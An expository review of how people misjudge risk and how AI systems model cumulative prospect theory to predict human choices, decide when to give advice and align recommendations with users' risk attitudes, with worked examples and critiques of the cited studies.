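Small samples can lead people to underestimate rare outcomes without any unusual weighting. Someone who tries an option seven times has a 70% chance of never seeing an outcome that occurs 5% of the time. After 20 tries, the chance is still 36%. People who see the outcome early will overestimate it, so the average estimate is correct even though most people's estimates are too low.

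Recency makes the effective sample even smaller. A person who has tried an option 20 times but remembers mainly the last few results judges it as if she had tried it only a few times.

In 2018, Dirk Wulff and colleagues combined more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people, in experiments where people could sample the options before choosing. They found a reliable gap between these choices and choices based on descriptions of the options, and its size depended on the kind of problem. Small samples were the largest cause, because people who could choose when to stop often stopped before they saw every outcome. Recent results had more influence than earlier ones only when people decided when to stop. This may be because people tend to stop after a result that settles their minds, which makes the last result look influential. But a gap remained even when people saw outcomes about as often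 as the true probabilities implied. When one option was safe, there were also signs that people weighted probabilities differently after experience than after description.

Ludvig and Spetch removed rare outcomes. Their participants chose repeatedly between colored doors. One door always gave 20 points, and another gave either 40 or nothing with equal probability. Two more doors had matching losses. Participants also chose between written versions of the same options. In the first experiment, 56 students showed the usual reflection effect with the written gambles but the reverse with the doors, where they gambled more for gains than for losses.

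Ludvig and Spetch measured reflection as how often each person gambled on losses minus how often they gambled on gains. This score differed between the written gambles and the doors, with an effect size of d = 0.60. The students had seen the better outcome almost exactly half the time, so neither small samples nor rare events can explain the result.

Perhaps seeing each result immediately had put people in a more emotional state. A second experiment tested this by showing 27 students their results only during training, not during the choices that counted. The gap was about the same size (d = 0.54). Reflection again reversed for the doors but was no longer significant for the written gambles. Both samples were small, and the students received course credit, not money.

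Ludvig and Spetch suggested that people may have a separate value function for experienced outcomes. A simpler explanation is that people remember the best and worst outcomes more easily. In an experiment that mixes gains with losses, the best outcome is winning 40 points and the worst is losing 40. Remembering these more easily than the zeros would make the risky gain seem better than it is and the risky loss seem worse. In later experiments, Christopher Madan, Ludvig and Spetch found that people tended to recall the extreme outcomes first and to think they had occurred more often.

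This explanation may also explain why Yechiam, Zahavi and Arditi found the ordinary reflection effect, even though they too had people learn 50-50 gambles by trying them. They presented gains and losses in separate blocks. In a block with only gains, getting nothing is the worst outcome, so it is as extreme as the prize and should be just as memorable. The two experiments differed in other ways too, so a fair test would vary only whether gains and losses are mixed.

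Small samples matter most when an outcome is rare, and memory for extremes can matter even when it isn't. The two can also work against each other, because rare outcomes are often extreme and people remember them well once they have seen them.

An investor who reads that failing companies recover 5% of the time is likely to give that chance too much weight and hold her shares. If she has instead followed 12 such companies, there is a 54% chance that none of them recovered. She may then see no reason to hold her shares and may sell at once, as the AI system recommends, although the chance of recovery is still 5%. If exactly one recovered, she would estimate the chance at about 8%, and she may remember that case best. The same problem affects users who learn an AI system's error rate by using it.

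## Predicting how people act on risks and on AI recommendations

To predict whether the investor will sell her failing shares, an AI system needs a rule that turns the value of each option into the probability that she will choose it. Many systems use the same rule and differ mainly in how they calculate value.

### The two formulas

In the noisy-rational model, the probability that a person chooses option a is

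P(a) = exp(θ × R(a)) / (the sum of exp(θ × R) over all the options).

R is an option's expected reward, and the higher θ is, the more reliably the person picks the option with the highest R. If θ is 0, she chooses at random.

In thousands of dollars, the expected reward is −9 for selling and −9.5 for holding. The model predicts a 62% chance that the investor sells when θ = 1 and a 92% chance when θ = 5.

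Kwon and colleagues keep the formula but replace expected reward with the option's value under CPT. With the 1992 medians, selling is worth −15.6 and holding −14.5, so with θ = 1 the investor holds with 74% probability. They also rescale the decision weights to add up to one, which the 1992 theory does not require.

The CPT version needs five more parameters: two exponents, two weighting parameters and the loss-aversion factor. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with too little data could overfit these parameters, fitting them to chance variation in the data as if it reflected stable habits.

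### Drivers at a yellow light

In Kwon and colleagues' first study, a self-driving car is about to turn left across the path of an oncoming driver. Her light is yellow, and the car has to predict whether she will stop. The researchers asked 30 people online to imagine being that driver, on the way to return a rental car. Running a red light would get them a $500 ticket, but stopping would make them late and bring a smaller, certain fine.

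The chance that the light would turn red was either 5% or 95%. Some questions stated the chance, some gave it as a record of earlier drivers (the light had turned red for 19 of 380), and some gave no figure. People answered each question once within eight seconds and once without a time limit.

Most people chose to stop in every condition. Stopping was the better choice on average at 95% but the worse one at 5%, where the expected cost of a ticket was $25, less than the late fine. When one option was much better than the other, people chose it 93% of the time, so they were not simply careless.

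Stopping at 5% fits the fourfold pattern, since people accepted a certain cost to avoid an unlikely loss. Stopping at 95% fits less clearly. The 1992 medians imply that a driver would accelerate if the late fine were above about $416, and people in this condition were roughly risk neutral under the fitted model.

Kwon and colleagues measured prediction error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted shares match the actual ones and grows as they differ more. They report its logarithm, so a more negative number means a smaller error. The average was −5.7 for the CPT model and −3.3 for the noisy-rational model. The CPT model's whole advantage came from the 5% condition. At 95%, where most people made the better choice, the two models did about equally well.

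The survey does not show that the CPT model would prevent crashes. A crash becomes likely when the car predicts that the driver will stop and she accelerates. The people in the survey made the opposite mistake by stopping, so a car that predicted they would accelerate would only wait unnecessarily. The aggressive drivers that Kwon and colleagues tested were simulated.

### Stacking cups with a robot

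In the second task, a person and a robot arm built a tower from five cups. A stable tower always stood and earned 20 points. An unstable tower earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. The robot had to guess which tower the person wanted so that it could reach for a different cup than the person did.

Fifty people made the choice online after watching five videos of each tower. The unstable tower stayed up in one of its five videos, and most people chose the stable one. The error was −8.7 for the CPT model and −1.3 for the noisy-rational model. When most people choose the worse option, the noisy-rational model can do no better than predict an even split. If the logarithms are natural, that prediction has an error of −1.3 when about 85% of people choose the same tower.

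Ten people then built towers with the robot in a laboratory. After ten practice trials, each person built one tower while the robot used the noisy-rational model and one while it used CPT. People built the stable tower in 75% of trials. With the noisy-rational model, the robot predicted that they would build the unstable tower, so it often reached for the cup the person wanted and had to plan a new movement.

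People finished sooner with the CPT robot, by an average of about 0.9 standard deviations of the difference between a person's two times. The robot's arm also traveled a shorter distance, and people rated their work with it as more efficient. They preferred it only marginally, and their ratings of how well it understood them did not differ significantly.

This is good evidence that correct predictions save time but weaker evidence for CPT. A robot that had counted which tower people usually built would also have reached for the right cup. Kwon and colleagues fitted each model to the same choices they used to score it, and a model with six adjustable parameters can easily match the share of people who chose one of two towers. Their significance tests do not solve this problem. They appear to compare 30 repeated fits of each model, since the test for the 50 online participants has only 29 degrees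 of freedom.

CPT with its standard parameters, the 1992 medians, would have wrongly predicted the unstable tower. The stable tower has a value of 20^0.88, or 14.0. The 20% chance of 105 points has a weight of 0.261, so the unstable tower has a value of 0.261 × 105^0.88, or 15.7. The model would predict the stable tower only if either the weight were below about 0.23 or the exponent were below about 0.81.

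The participants had also learned the odds from videos or practice. The 1992 medians were estimated from choices with stated odds, so the description-experience gap may make them the wrong starting point for a robot whose partners learn the odds by trying.

Kwon and colleagues ran a fairer test with 17 people who played two maze games. In each game, the player had a 95% chance of being in one version of the maze and a 5% chance of being in another, with different rewards. The researchers fitted both models to each person's moves in one game, and CPT was significantly better at predicting that person's moves in the other.

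In the test maze, 12 of the 17 gave up a certain 2 points for a 5% chance of winning 25. In another part, 15 avoided a path with a 5% chance of losing 10 points, although its average payoff was higher. Both majority choices fit the fourfold pattern and the predictions from the 1992 medians.

The table compares the towers and the first maze choice with two sets of published parameters. The last column uses the averages from Imai and colleagues' meta-analysis of 812 estimates.

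| Choice | Most people chose | Value of gamble, 1992 medians | Value of gamble, meta-analysis averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 for certain, or a 20% chance of 105 | 20 for certain | 22.8 (predicts gamble) | 15.4 (predicts 20 for certain) |
| 2 for certain, or a 5% chance of 25 | The gamble | 2.5 (predicts gamble) | 1.0 (predicts 2 for certain) |

Each set of parameters correctly predicts only one of the two majority choices. Different people made the two choices, so one set need not fit both. But a designer who copies parameters from a paper cannot assume that they will predict even which option most people will choose in a new task.

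### Whether people accept a loan prediction

An AI recommendation adds a further risk because it may be wrong. Wang, Lu and Yin (2022), in *Will You Accept the AI Recommendation?*, tested whether CPT could help predict when people follow AI recommendations. Each of 404 online workers judged whether 40 loan applicants would default. For every applicant, an AI model gave a prediction and a confidence level, which the researchers had calibrated so that predictions with 80% confidence were right about 80% of the time. The workers then accepted or rejected the prediction without learning whether they had been right.

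A correct answer earned 10 points. A wrong answer cost 5 points for 190 of the workers and 20 points for the other 214. Wang and colleagues weighted the probability that the AI model was right with the function

w(p) = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

If k is below 1, the curve has the usual inverted S shape and pulls probabilities toward 50%, while a k above 1 pushes them toward 0 or 100%. The average estimate of k was 0.63 with the high penalty and 1.99 with the low one, so a probability of 80% would count as about 71% when the penalty was high and 94% when it was low.

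This weighting can never change which action the model favors. Let a correct answer be worth 1 and a wrong one −b, and let c be the AI model's confidence. Then

value of accepting = w(c) − b × (1 − w(c)),

value of rejecting = (1 − w(c)) − b × w(c),

and the difference between them is (1 + b) × (2w(c) − 1). Accepting is better whenever w(c) is above 50%. Because the curve is symmetric, this happens exactly when c is above 50%, whatever k and b are. The weighting affects only the size of the difference, and so how reliably people choose the better action.

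Loss aversion would not change the preferred action either. Accepting and rejecting lead to the same two outcomes, being right or wrong, and one of them makes being right more likely. Any theory in which people prefer a higher chance of the better outcome predicts that they will choose that action. Attitudes to risk can reverse the choice only if the outcomes differ between the actions, for example if approving a bad loan costs more than refusing a good one, or if one option is certain, as when the investor sells her shares.

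The table shows what the formula predicts for a confidence of 80%, with θ set to 1 in both groups for illustration.

| | Low penalty | High penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of accepting, no probability weighting | 71% | 86% |
| Chance of accepting, with the estimated k | 79% | 77% |

Without weighting, a higher penalty makes people choose the better action more reliably, because more is at stake. The two estimates of k nearly cancel this effect. They could therefore differ because people's choices did not become more consistent as the stakes rose, contrary to the formula's assumption, rather than because people perceived probabilities differently. The actual model estimated θ separately for each group, so the table is only an illustration.

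### What the person already thinks

People also have their own opinion of a loan. Models that left this out predicted their decisions less well than logistic regression, a standard statistical method that used only the loan's features and the AI model's output. In the best of the models without people's own opinions, people accept recommendations at a fixed rate, regardless of the AI model's confidence.

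Wang and colleagues therefore combined the AI model's confidence with the person's own. They estimated the person's confidence from a pilot study in which 211 other people judged loans without help, so the estimate reflects an average person rather than the individual making the decision.

The AI model's confidence and the person's own are easiest to combine as odds. If the AI model is 80% confident in its answer, the odds are 4 to 1. If a person is 60% confident in the same answer, her odds are 1.5 to 1, and multiplying the two gives 6 to 1, or 86%. If she is 60% confident in the opposite answer, dividing 4 by 1.5 gives 2.7 to 1, or 73%. If she is more confident in the opposite answer than the AI model is in its own, the result falls below 50% and rejecting the recommendation becomes the preferred action, a reversal that the weighting can't produce.

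The best-fitting rule first reduces both confidences by raising their odds to a power d between 0 and 1, and then applies the weighting function. Together, these steps give

final odds = (AI model's odds × person's odds)^(d × k).

The model's predictions depend only on the product of d and k, so no amount of data from this experiment could separate them. A k of 2 with a d of 0.5 gives the same predictions as no weighting (k = 1) with a d of 1. The estimate of 1.99 is therefore not evidence that people exaggerated high probabilities when the stakes were low. The estimate of 0.63 is more informative because d cannot exceed 1, so the product is at most 0.63 and the fitted model pulled beliefs toward 50% when the stakes were high. The estimate cannot show whether this happened before or after people combined the two opinions.

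This also helps explain why replacing the CPT weighting with plain expected utility made no significant difference to the predictions. The best models only matched logistic regression on average, though their results varied less. Including the person's own judgment did improve the predictions. With the higher penalty, people believed the AI model's answer less and relied more on their own opinion.

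Li, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, object that models of this kind apply to only one form of AI assistance. An AI system might instead show its recommendation only after the person has made an initial decision, or explain which facts matter without recommending anything. Their model starts with the weight a person gives each fact about a case when deciding alone, then estimates how the assistance changes those weights. In a diabetes-prediction task, it predicted people's decisions better than the other models in the study. Explanations seemed to redirect the attention of intuitive decision makers more than that of reflective ones.

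### Deciding when to advise

Predicting whether someone will accept advice can help a system decide whether to give it. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024), in *The Value of AI Advice*, consider experts who receive advice after making their own decision. Advice that agrees with the expert's decision does not change it, while advice that disagrees may correct a mistake but takes the expert time to consider.

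Suppose every wrong decision costs 1, the advice has a probability q of being right, the expert accepts it with probability a, and considering it costs α. Their rule then recommends giving contradictory advice only if

a × (2q − 1) > α.

If the advice is 80% likely to be right and the expert accepts it half the time, its expected benefit is 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.30. If the burden of considering it is 0.10, the system should show the advice. If the expert would accept it only 15% of the time, the expected benefit is 0.09, and the system should withhold the advice even though it is probably right.

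Wolczynski and colleagues tested the rule on data about heart disease, loans and employees who quit. One simulated doctor diagnosed men with 90% accuracy and women with 60%, but was 97.5% confident about both. The system gave 65% of its contradictory advice about women, although most patients were men. It also learned to give more accurate and more confident advice about women, so the doctor was nearly twice as likely to accept it as to accept advice from a system trained only for accuracy. Across the experiments, once the burden of considering advice was included, the accuracy-only system often produced a worse overall result than the doctor deciding alone, even where the system was more accurate than the doctor.

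Wolczynski and colleagues used real patient records but simulated the experts' decisions, their confidence and their acceptance of advice. For acceptance, they used Wang and colleagues' formula with a penalty half as large as the reward and a k of 0.63. Wang and colleagues had found a k of 1.99 for that penalty, and 0.63 when the penalty was twice the reward. The choice of k can change the acceptance rate substantially. For example, if the AI system is 90% confident and the expert is 80% confident in the opposite answer, the formula with Wolczynski and colleagues' other settings gives an acceptance rate of 86% when k is 0.63 and 99% when it is 1.99.

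In another simulation, a missed disease counted three times as much as a false alarm, so attitudes to risk could change which advice a doctor prefers. Wolczynski and colleagues modelled this by multiplying the chance of accepting advice by 1.5 when it warned of a disease and by 0.5 when it dismissed one, but they did not derive this adjustment from CPT. When the system contradicted the doctor, it then nearly always recommended a diagnosis of disease. The doctor made 17.6% more errors in total than when working alone, but missed fewer diseases.

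Evidence from real people supports a simpler approach that needs no value function or probability weighting. *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance* (2024) assumes that people follow advice only when their confidence in their own judgment is below some threshold. An AI model's accuracy then matters only in those cases, so its training should give them more weight. If the threshold is unknown and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best weight for a case is 1 minus the person's confidence. In randomized experiments, people who worked with a model trained this way made significantly more accurate decisions than those with a standard model. Most of the gain came from cases in which they were unsure.

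### Games and delayed results

Some researchers use CPT to simulate people competing with AI systems. In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) simulated players in repeated, simple two-player games. The "AI" players learned to maximize average reward, while the "humans" used CPT with the 1992 median parameters. Some of the "humans" knew all the payoffs from the start, and others had to learn the game.

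In the prisoner's dilemma, nearly all pairs ended up betraying each other, as standard theory predicts. In some versions of one other game, cumulative prospect theory (CPT) preferences changed nearly half of a learning human's decisions. But changes in behavior often had little effect on rewards, so the simulations do not show whether CPT preferences put a person at a disadvantage against an AI system.

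Some results depend on assumptions unrelated to prospect theory. In Waldner and colleagues' model of the game of chicken, two informed humans never give way and lose 10 points every round, because each assumes that the other will back down. The model shows what the 1992 parameters imply if they hold in these games, an assumption nobody tested. Waldner and colleagues say it is not meant to predict what people do.

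*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) analyzed data from 26 people who played six rounds of a naval game. Once a minute, each player divided five aircraft between attack and defense. One AI system advised on attack and another on defense. The final score depended on the whole series of decisions, so players could not easily tell which decision had caused a bad result.

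After large losses, players moved toward more defensive strategies than they did after large gains (p = 0.043). With a looser definition of good and bad results, the difference was not significant. Parakh and Feigh call the defensive strategies loss-averse based on where players sent their aircraft. They did not estimate a loss-aversion factor or fit CPT.

Players scored higher when they sent defenders late and gradually, but the defensive AI system advised sending them immediately and together. After bad games, many players left their defense unchanged and delayed their attacks, which mattered less, so they seemed to be correcting the wrong decision. Delaying attacks may also have been a reasonable way to keep aircraft in reserve, and the difficulty changed from game to game, so a bad strategy was not always the cause of a bad score. Still, a model that treats each gamble separately cannot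 predict which past decision, or which AI system, a person will blame.

### Models learned from large collections of choices

Researchers can let a computer learn the pattern from many choices instead of choosing a theory and estimating a few parameters. Joshua Peterson and colleagues did this in 2021 with the largest experiment on risky choice until then, which covered thousands of gambles. They restricted the structure of their neural networks so that a psychologist could read each one as a theory. The results reproduced ideas such as a curved value function and probability weighting, but a more accurate model let these functions change with the set of gambles on offer. This is consistent with the trouble that models with fixed parameters have with the towers and the maze.

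Centaur, a model that Marcel Binz and colleagues published in 2025, predicts choices in many tasks besides gambles. They further trained a large language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the choices of people left out of the training better than existing psychological models did, and it also predicted choices in some tasks with new stories or altered rules. Its predictions are harder to interpret than CPT's. Researchers can trace a wrong CPT prediction about the investor to a particular weight or exponent, which is harder with Centaur because it has billions of adjustable numbers.

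A designer with 30 survey answers cannot train such a model from scratch, but could ask an existing language model what people will do. In 2024, Ryan Liu and colleagues tested this with several leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. When the models predicted or imitated people's choices between gambles, their answers followed expected value more closely than the real choices did. Newer models may do better, but a system with this tendency would predict that the investor will sell.

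The same study found that when people interpret others' behavior, they also tend to assume those others choose rationally, and that the language models drew conclusions very similar to people's. If the investor holds her shares, a system that makes this assumption may infer that she expects the price to recover, when she may only want to avoid a sure loss.

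## Whose risk attitude a recommendation should follow

A system that correctly predicts the investor will hold her failing shares must still decide what to recommend. It can match the risk attitude her choices show, correct that attitude toward expected utility, or ignore it and recommend the option with the highest expected value. The table applies these three policies to a person whose choices fit the 1992 medians. The last two columns give the highest price at which the system would recommend insurance.

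| Policy | Failing shares | Insurance against a 5% chance of losing $100 | Insurance against a 40% chance of losing $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match her attitude | Hold | $8.30 | $34 |
| Correct toward expected utility | Sell | $3.30 | $35 |
| Use expected value | Sell | $5 | $40 |

The correction shown here removes probability weighting but keeps the value function, which is convex for losses. A designer might regard this convexity as another distortion and replace the value function with a utility curve over total wealth. Such a curve is almost straight across a range of $100, so the corrected prices would be close to $5 and $40.

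### Matching the person's own attitude

The case for matching has two premises: people are entitled to decide how much risk to take with their own money, and their past choices show how much they want to take.

How much it matters that a recommendation follows a person's own risk attitude depends on why they care about risk. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, imagine a financial adviser who makes an extremely risky bet with a cautious client's retirement savings. The bet pays off, and the client ends up with slightly more than a safe investment would have earned. She has lost nothing she values if she was cautious only to make sure she had enough money, but the bet still harmed her if she minds having her savings put at risk.

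One objection is that the investor's right to decide does not entitle her to advice that agrees with her, since she can still hold her shares after a system advises her to sell. The objection is weaker when the system trades on her behalf, or when she follows its advice without checking it. Her right to decide also has limits when other people share the risk. As Clatterbuck and colleagues note, a self-driving car should not copy a passenger who likes to drive 30 miles an hour over the speed limit.

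The premise about past choices is harder to defend. The prices that students in Harbaugh's study gave for a likely loss implied risk seeking, but most of their direct choices implied risk aversion. The designer of a matching system would have to decide which attitude to match.

A person's attitudes toward short-term and long-term risks can also conflict. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a broker's hypothetical results for $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014. A conservative portfolio would have grown to about $390,000, with a largest loss of 14% along the way, and an aggressive one to about $892,000, with a largest loss of 44%. If a client fears both a bad year and a poor retirement, the system has two cautious attitudes to consider, the first favoring the conservative portfolio and the second the aggressive one.

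### Recommending by expected value

The main argument for expected value is that people make many small choices, and the cost of caution adds up. Suppose someone buys 100 policies at $8.30 each, and each covers an independent 5% chance of losing $100. She pays $830 to avoid losses that average $500. Going without insurance would leave her worse off only if she had nine or more losses, which has a probability of about 6%.

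The expected gains lost by refusing favorable gambles also add up. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a coin toss that pays $1,000 for heads and costs $750 for tails. One toss gains $125 on average but has a 50% chance of losing money, while a hundred tosses gain $12,500 on average with about a 7% chance of an overall loss.

This argument requires choices that are numerous, largely independent and small enough that a bad run doesn't use up the person's money. Decisions about insuring household appliances may meet these conditions, but decisions about shares often don't, because many shares fall together in a crash. A company that advises thousands of clients may see results close to the average, but each client gets only her own. Expected value also doesn't account for how much a loss would hurt. By that standard, Bernoulli's merchant should leave his cargo uninsured even if losing it would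 ruin him.

The philosopher Lara Buchak makes a different objection. She argues that caution can be reasonable even for someone who judges the odds correctly and knows exactly what each outcome is worth to her. In her theory, the value of a prospect with two outcomes is

u(worse) + r(p) × (u(better) − u(worse)),

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is smaller than p, she gives more importance to the worse outcome. Buchak regards this as a reasonable strategy for someone who would rather guarantee herself something decent than make something excellent merely possible.

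Suppose that r(p) = p² and that utility is proportional to money. A 5% chance of losing $100 is then as bad as a sure loss of $9.75, so paying $8.30 for insurance is not a mistake. But the same attitude makes the investor's gamble as bad as a sure loss of $9,975, so she should sell her shares for a loss of $9,000. Buchak's theory could produce the whole fourfold pattern if r had an inverted S shape. But her argument about guaranteeing something decent would not justify that shape, because an inverted S makes people favor long shots.

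### Correcting toward expected utility

The argument for correction assumes that a person has stable values for outcomes, that probability weighting and loss aversion distort how her choices reflect those values, and that expected utility is the right way to combine values with probabilities. Decision analysts usually measure utilities by asking people about gambles and assuming that their answers follow expected utility. In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) used the argument's assumptions to propose a different method. They interpret the answers with prospect theory, then use the corrected utilities to recommend the option with the highest expected utility.

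To illustrate the correction, suppose a patient says that living with a chronic illness is as good as a treatment with a 90% chance of full health and a 10% chance of death. If death has a utility of 0 and full health a utility of 1, then living with the illness has a utility of 0.9 under expected utility.

Prospect theory gives a much lower number. Because the patient adjusts the odds of the treatment while the illness stays fixed, she probably takes the illness as her reference point. Full health is then a gain of 1 − U and death a loss of U, where U is the utility of the illness. If she finds the two options equally good,

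w⁺(0.9) × (1 − U) = λ × w⁻(0.1) × U,

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the weighting functions for gains and losses and λ is the loss-aversion factor. With the 1992 medians, w⁺(0.9) is 0.71, w⁻(0.1) is 0.17 and λ is 2.25, so U is about 0.65. She demanded good odds partly because she overweighted the small chance of death and counted death as a loss.

Another kind of question fixes the gamble and asks for an equally good sure outcome. Suppose the patient's answers to such questions equate the illness with an 85% chance of full health. People seem to use death as their reference point in these questions, so every outcome is a gain and U is w⁺(0.85), which is also about 0.65. Expected utility would give the illness a utility of 0.85 from these questions and 0.90 from the earlier kind. In the 2001 experiment, the correction removed the discrepancy between the two kinds of question.

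Correcting a patient's utilities for bias can reverse the advice. Suppose that a surgeon offers an operation with an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of death. If the patient's utility for living with the illness is 0.9, maximizing expected utility means refusing the operation. If the corrected utility is 0.65, it means operating, although the patient has just said that she would need a 90% chance of success. Bleichrodt and colleagues propose using corrected utilities if the biases can't be resolved in an interactive session with the person.

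In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticized the assumption that stable values lie beneath the distorted choices. They argued that this approach treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, without evidence that such an agent exists. A person who reasons perfectly might still feel differently about an outcome when she sees it as a loss, and she can't work out by logic alone which feeling is correct. On this view, making two methods agree on 0.65 shows that the formula describes her answers well, but it doesn't show that 0.65 is what she really wants.

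Even if the stable values exist, a system may remove distortions that a particular person doesn't have. Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, criticize researchers who borrow CPT parameters from earlier studies. Most of the students in their real-money experiments behaved as if they considered only the net payment, despite the loss frame. Applying a loss-aversion factor of 2.25 to such people would introduce an error.

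Asking people different questions may be safer than using prospect theory to correct their answers. Bleichrodt et al. (2007), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk*, report that an earlier study found the utility of one health state ranged from 0.48 to 0.80 under expected utility, depending on the measurement method. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, compared five methods with 65 economics students. Prospect theory improved on expected utility when one option was certain, but not when both were risky, where expected utility was already consistent with the answers. Asking people to compare two gambles might therefore make the correction unnecessary.

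*Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) introduced the tradeoff method, which goes further by making the probability weights cancel. Suppose a person is indifferent between an even chance of $150 or $10 and an even chance of $100 or $50. She is also indifferent between an even chance of $210 or $10 and an even chance of $150 or $50. In both cases, the higher top prize exactly makes up for receiving $10 instead of $50. The step from $100 to $150 must therefore add as much utility as the step from $150 to $210, whatever weight she gives to an even chance.

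If Buchak's theory is right, removing every departure from expected utility also removes some reasonable caution, and none of these methods addresses this problem. The dispute over Oprea's riskless lotteries concerns the related question of whether probability weighting comes from error at all.

### A wrong inference from an insurance purchase

A system can also give bad advice by misreading what a person's choices reveal about her values. Suppose that someone is willing to pay up to $8.30 to avoid a 5% chance of losing $100. A system that assumes she weights probabilities correctly would calculate how bad the loss feels to her as

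$8.30 / 0.05 = $166.

Now she faces a 40% chance of losing $100, and insurance costs $60. The system multiplies 0.40 by $166, gets $66.40 and recommends the insurance. But if her choices follow CPT with the 1992 medians, she would pay only about $34 for it. The system's calculation treats the extra weight she gives a 5% chance as a strong dislike of losing $100. That error matters here because a 40% chance of loss gets a weight of about 0.39, so it is not overweighted.

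The recommended insurance costs $20 more than the average loss and would be rejected under all three decision policies in the opening table. The system was meant to respect the person's attitude to risk, but its advice doesn't fit her attitude, her corrected utilities or the expected value.

Buchak's theory, like CPT, is an alternative explanation of the $8.30. A person with Buchak's preferences, utility proportional to money and r(p) = p^1.69 would pay $8.30 to avoid the 5% chance, but about $58 to avoid the 40% chance. Asking one more question, about the 40% chance, would help to distinguish the three explanations, because they predict prices of $34, $58 and $66.

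### What choices cannot show

Asking a person more questions can separate explanations of her behavior that predict different choices, but some explanations predict the same choices in every situation. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function, which represents her goals, and a planner, which turns those goals into actions and includes all her biases. They prove that any reward function can explain any behavior if paired with a suitable planner.

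For example, the investor may want money and give too much weight to the 5% chance of recovery. She may instead want to avoid selling at a loss, and pursue that goal perfectly. She may even want to lose money and be systematically bad at it. Reversing both a person's goals and how she pursues them leaves all her choices unchanged but reverses what would help her.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. A program for the reversed explanation is hardly longer than one for the original. An even simpler explanation is that the investor's only goal is to do exactly what she does, so she never makes a mistake. A realistic explanation has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these details make it more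 complicated, but they don't prove it.

Observing more of the person's behavior can't help either, because the proof assumes the system already knows what she would do in every situation. Without assumptions about her rationality, whatever the system does could turn out at least half as bad for her as the worst possible outcome.

A system needs a normative assumption, meaning a judgment about which goals are plausible or what counts as a mistake. It could assume that people prefer more money to less when everything else is equal, which rules out the investor who wants to be poor. It could give more weight to choices people make after correctly describing the possible payments, or to decisions they still endorse after seeing the same problem framed in two ways. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people must share some assumptions of this kind, since they often agree about when someone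 else is being irrational. But these judgments vary between cultures, and people change their minds about their own values when the order of questions changes.

The 2001 correction also makes a normative assumption by treating probability weighting and loss aversion as mistakes and the shape of the utility curve as a preference. Researchers can use prospect theory to estimate how large each effect is, but not to determine which of them a person would be better off without.

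### AI agents that take risks for people

The choice of policy matters more when an AI system acts for a person than when it only advises her. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare two designs for such agents. A proxy agent represents its user and copies her attitude to risk. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developer sets the attitude to risk and users choose from a menu, as employees choose between conservative and aggressive retirement funds.

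They favor the menu in many contexts, partly because it prevents reckless behavior and partly because measured risk attitudes are unstable. They advise against training agents on choices between hypothetical lotteries. Instead, they suggest asking users to rate their general willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and assigning them to one of five profiles. An AI travel agent with the most cautious profile would get its user to the airport six hours before an international flight, and one with the boldest profile would allow an hour. The agent could then adjust to the user's behavior when she travels, without assuming that she has the same attitude to risk with her health or savings.

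In a survey of about 22,000 Germans by Thomas Dohmen and colleagues, people's general ratings of their own willingness to take risks were a fairly reliable guide to their risk taking. A single common factor accounted for about 60% of the variation in their attitudes across areas such as driving, health and money. But one score can't represent the fourfold pattern. The investor may insure her house and also gamble with her shares to escape a likely loss, and neither a cautious profile nor a bold one would fit both choices. She would need separate profiles for gains and losses, and for likely and unlikely outcomes.

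If a user's attitude to risk is unknown, Buchak recommends choosing as if the user had the most cautious reasonable attitude. She compares this to driving a carpool. A driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them with broken seat belts, but not to arrive late because she stopped to fix the belts. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that caution can also deprive people of gains, and that treating a loss as worse than a missed gain is already a form of risk aversion. Once a system knows the user's attitude, Buchak thinks the system should follow it.

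The organization that deploys a system may have its own reasons for caution. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) gives the example of a clinic that uses AI to read cancer scans. With the AI, doctors detect 80% of cancers instead of 72.5%, and correctly clear 80% of healthy patients instead of 77.5%. If only diagnostic accuracy matters, the clinic's expected utility rises from 0.18 to 0.40.

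However, in 1% of all cases a doctor using the AI system misses a cancer that she would have found alone. Lehner and Yeo assume that 80% of these errors are discovered and that each discovered error reduces the clinic's utility by 30 units through blame and lawsuits. After including these losses and some smaller effects, they calculate an expected utility of 0.15, so the clinic is better off without the tool even though it helps patients. The numbers are invented, but investment firms face a similar incentive if clients blame them more for losses than for missed gains. A firm may then give cautious advice because of its own exposure to blame rather than its clients' attitude to risk.

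### Automated investment advice

Robo-advisers, programs that recommend or manage investments, provide evidence from real decisions. In 2019, Francesco D'Acunto, Nagpurnanand Prabhala and Alberto Rossi studied a portfolio tool that a brokerage in India offered its clients. Investors who had owned only a few stocks diversified more after adopting the tool, and their portfolios became less volatile and performed better. Those who already owned more than ten stocks traded more, but their average performance did not improve. The tool also reduced the disposition effect and other common biases without eliminating them. Investors chose whether to adopt the tool, which makes its effects harder to measure.

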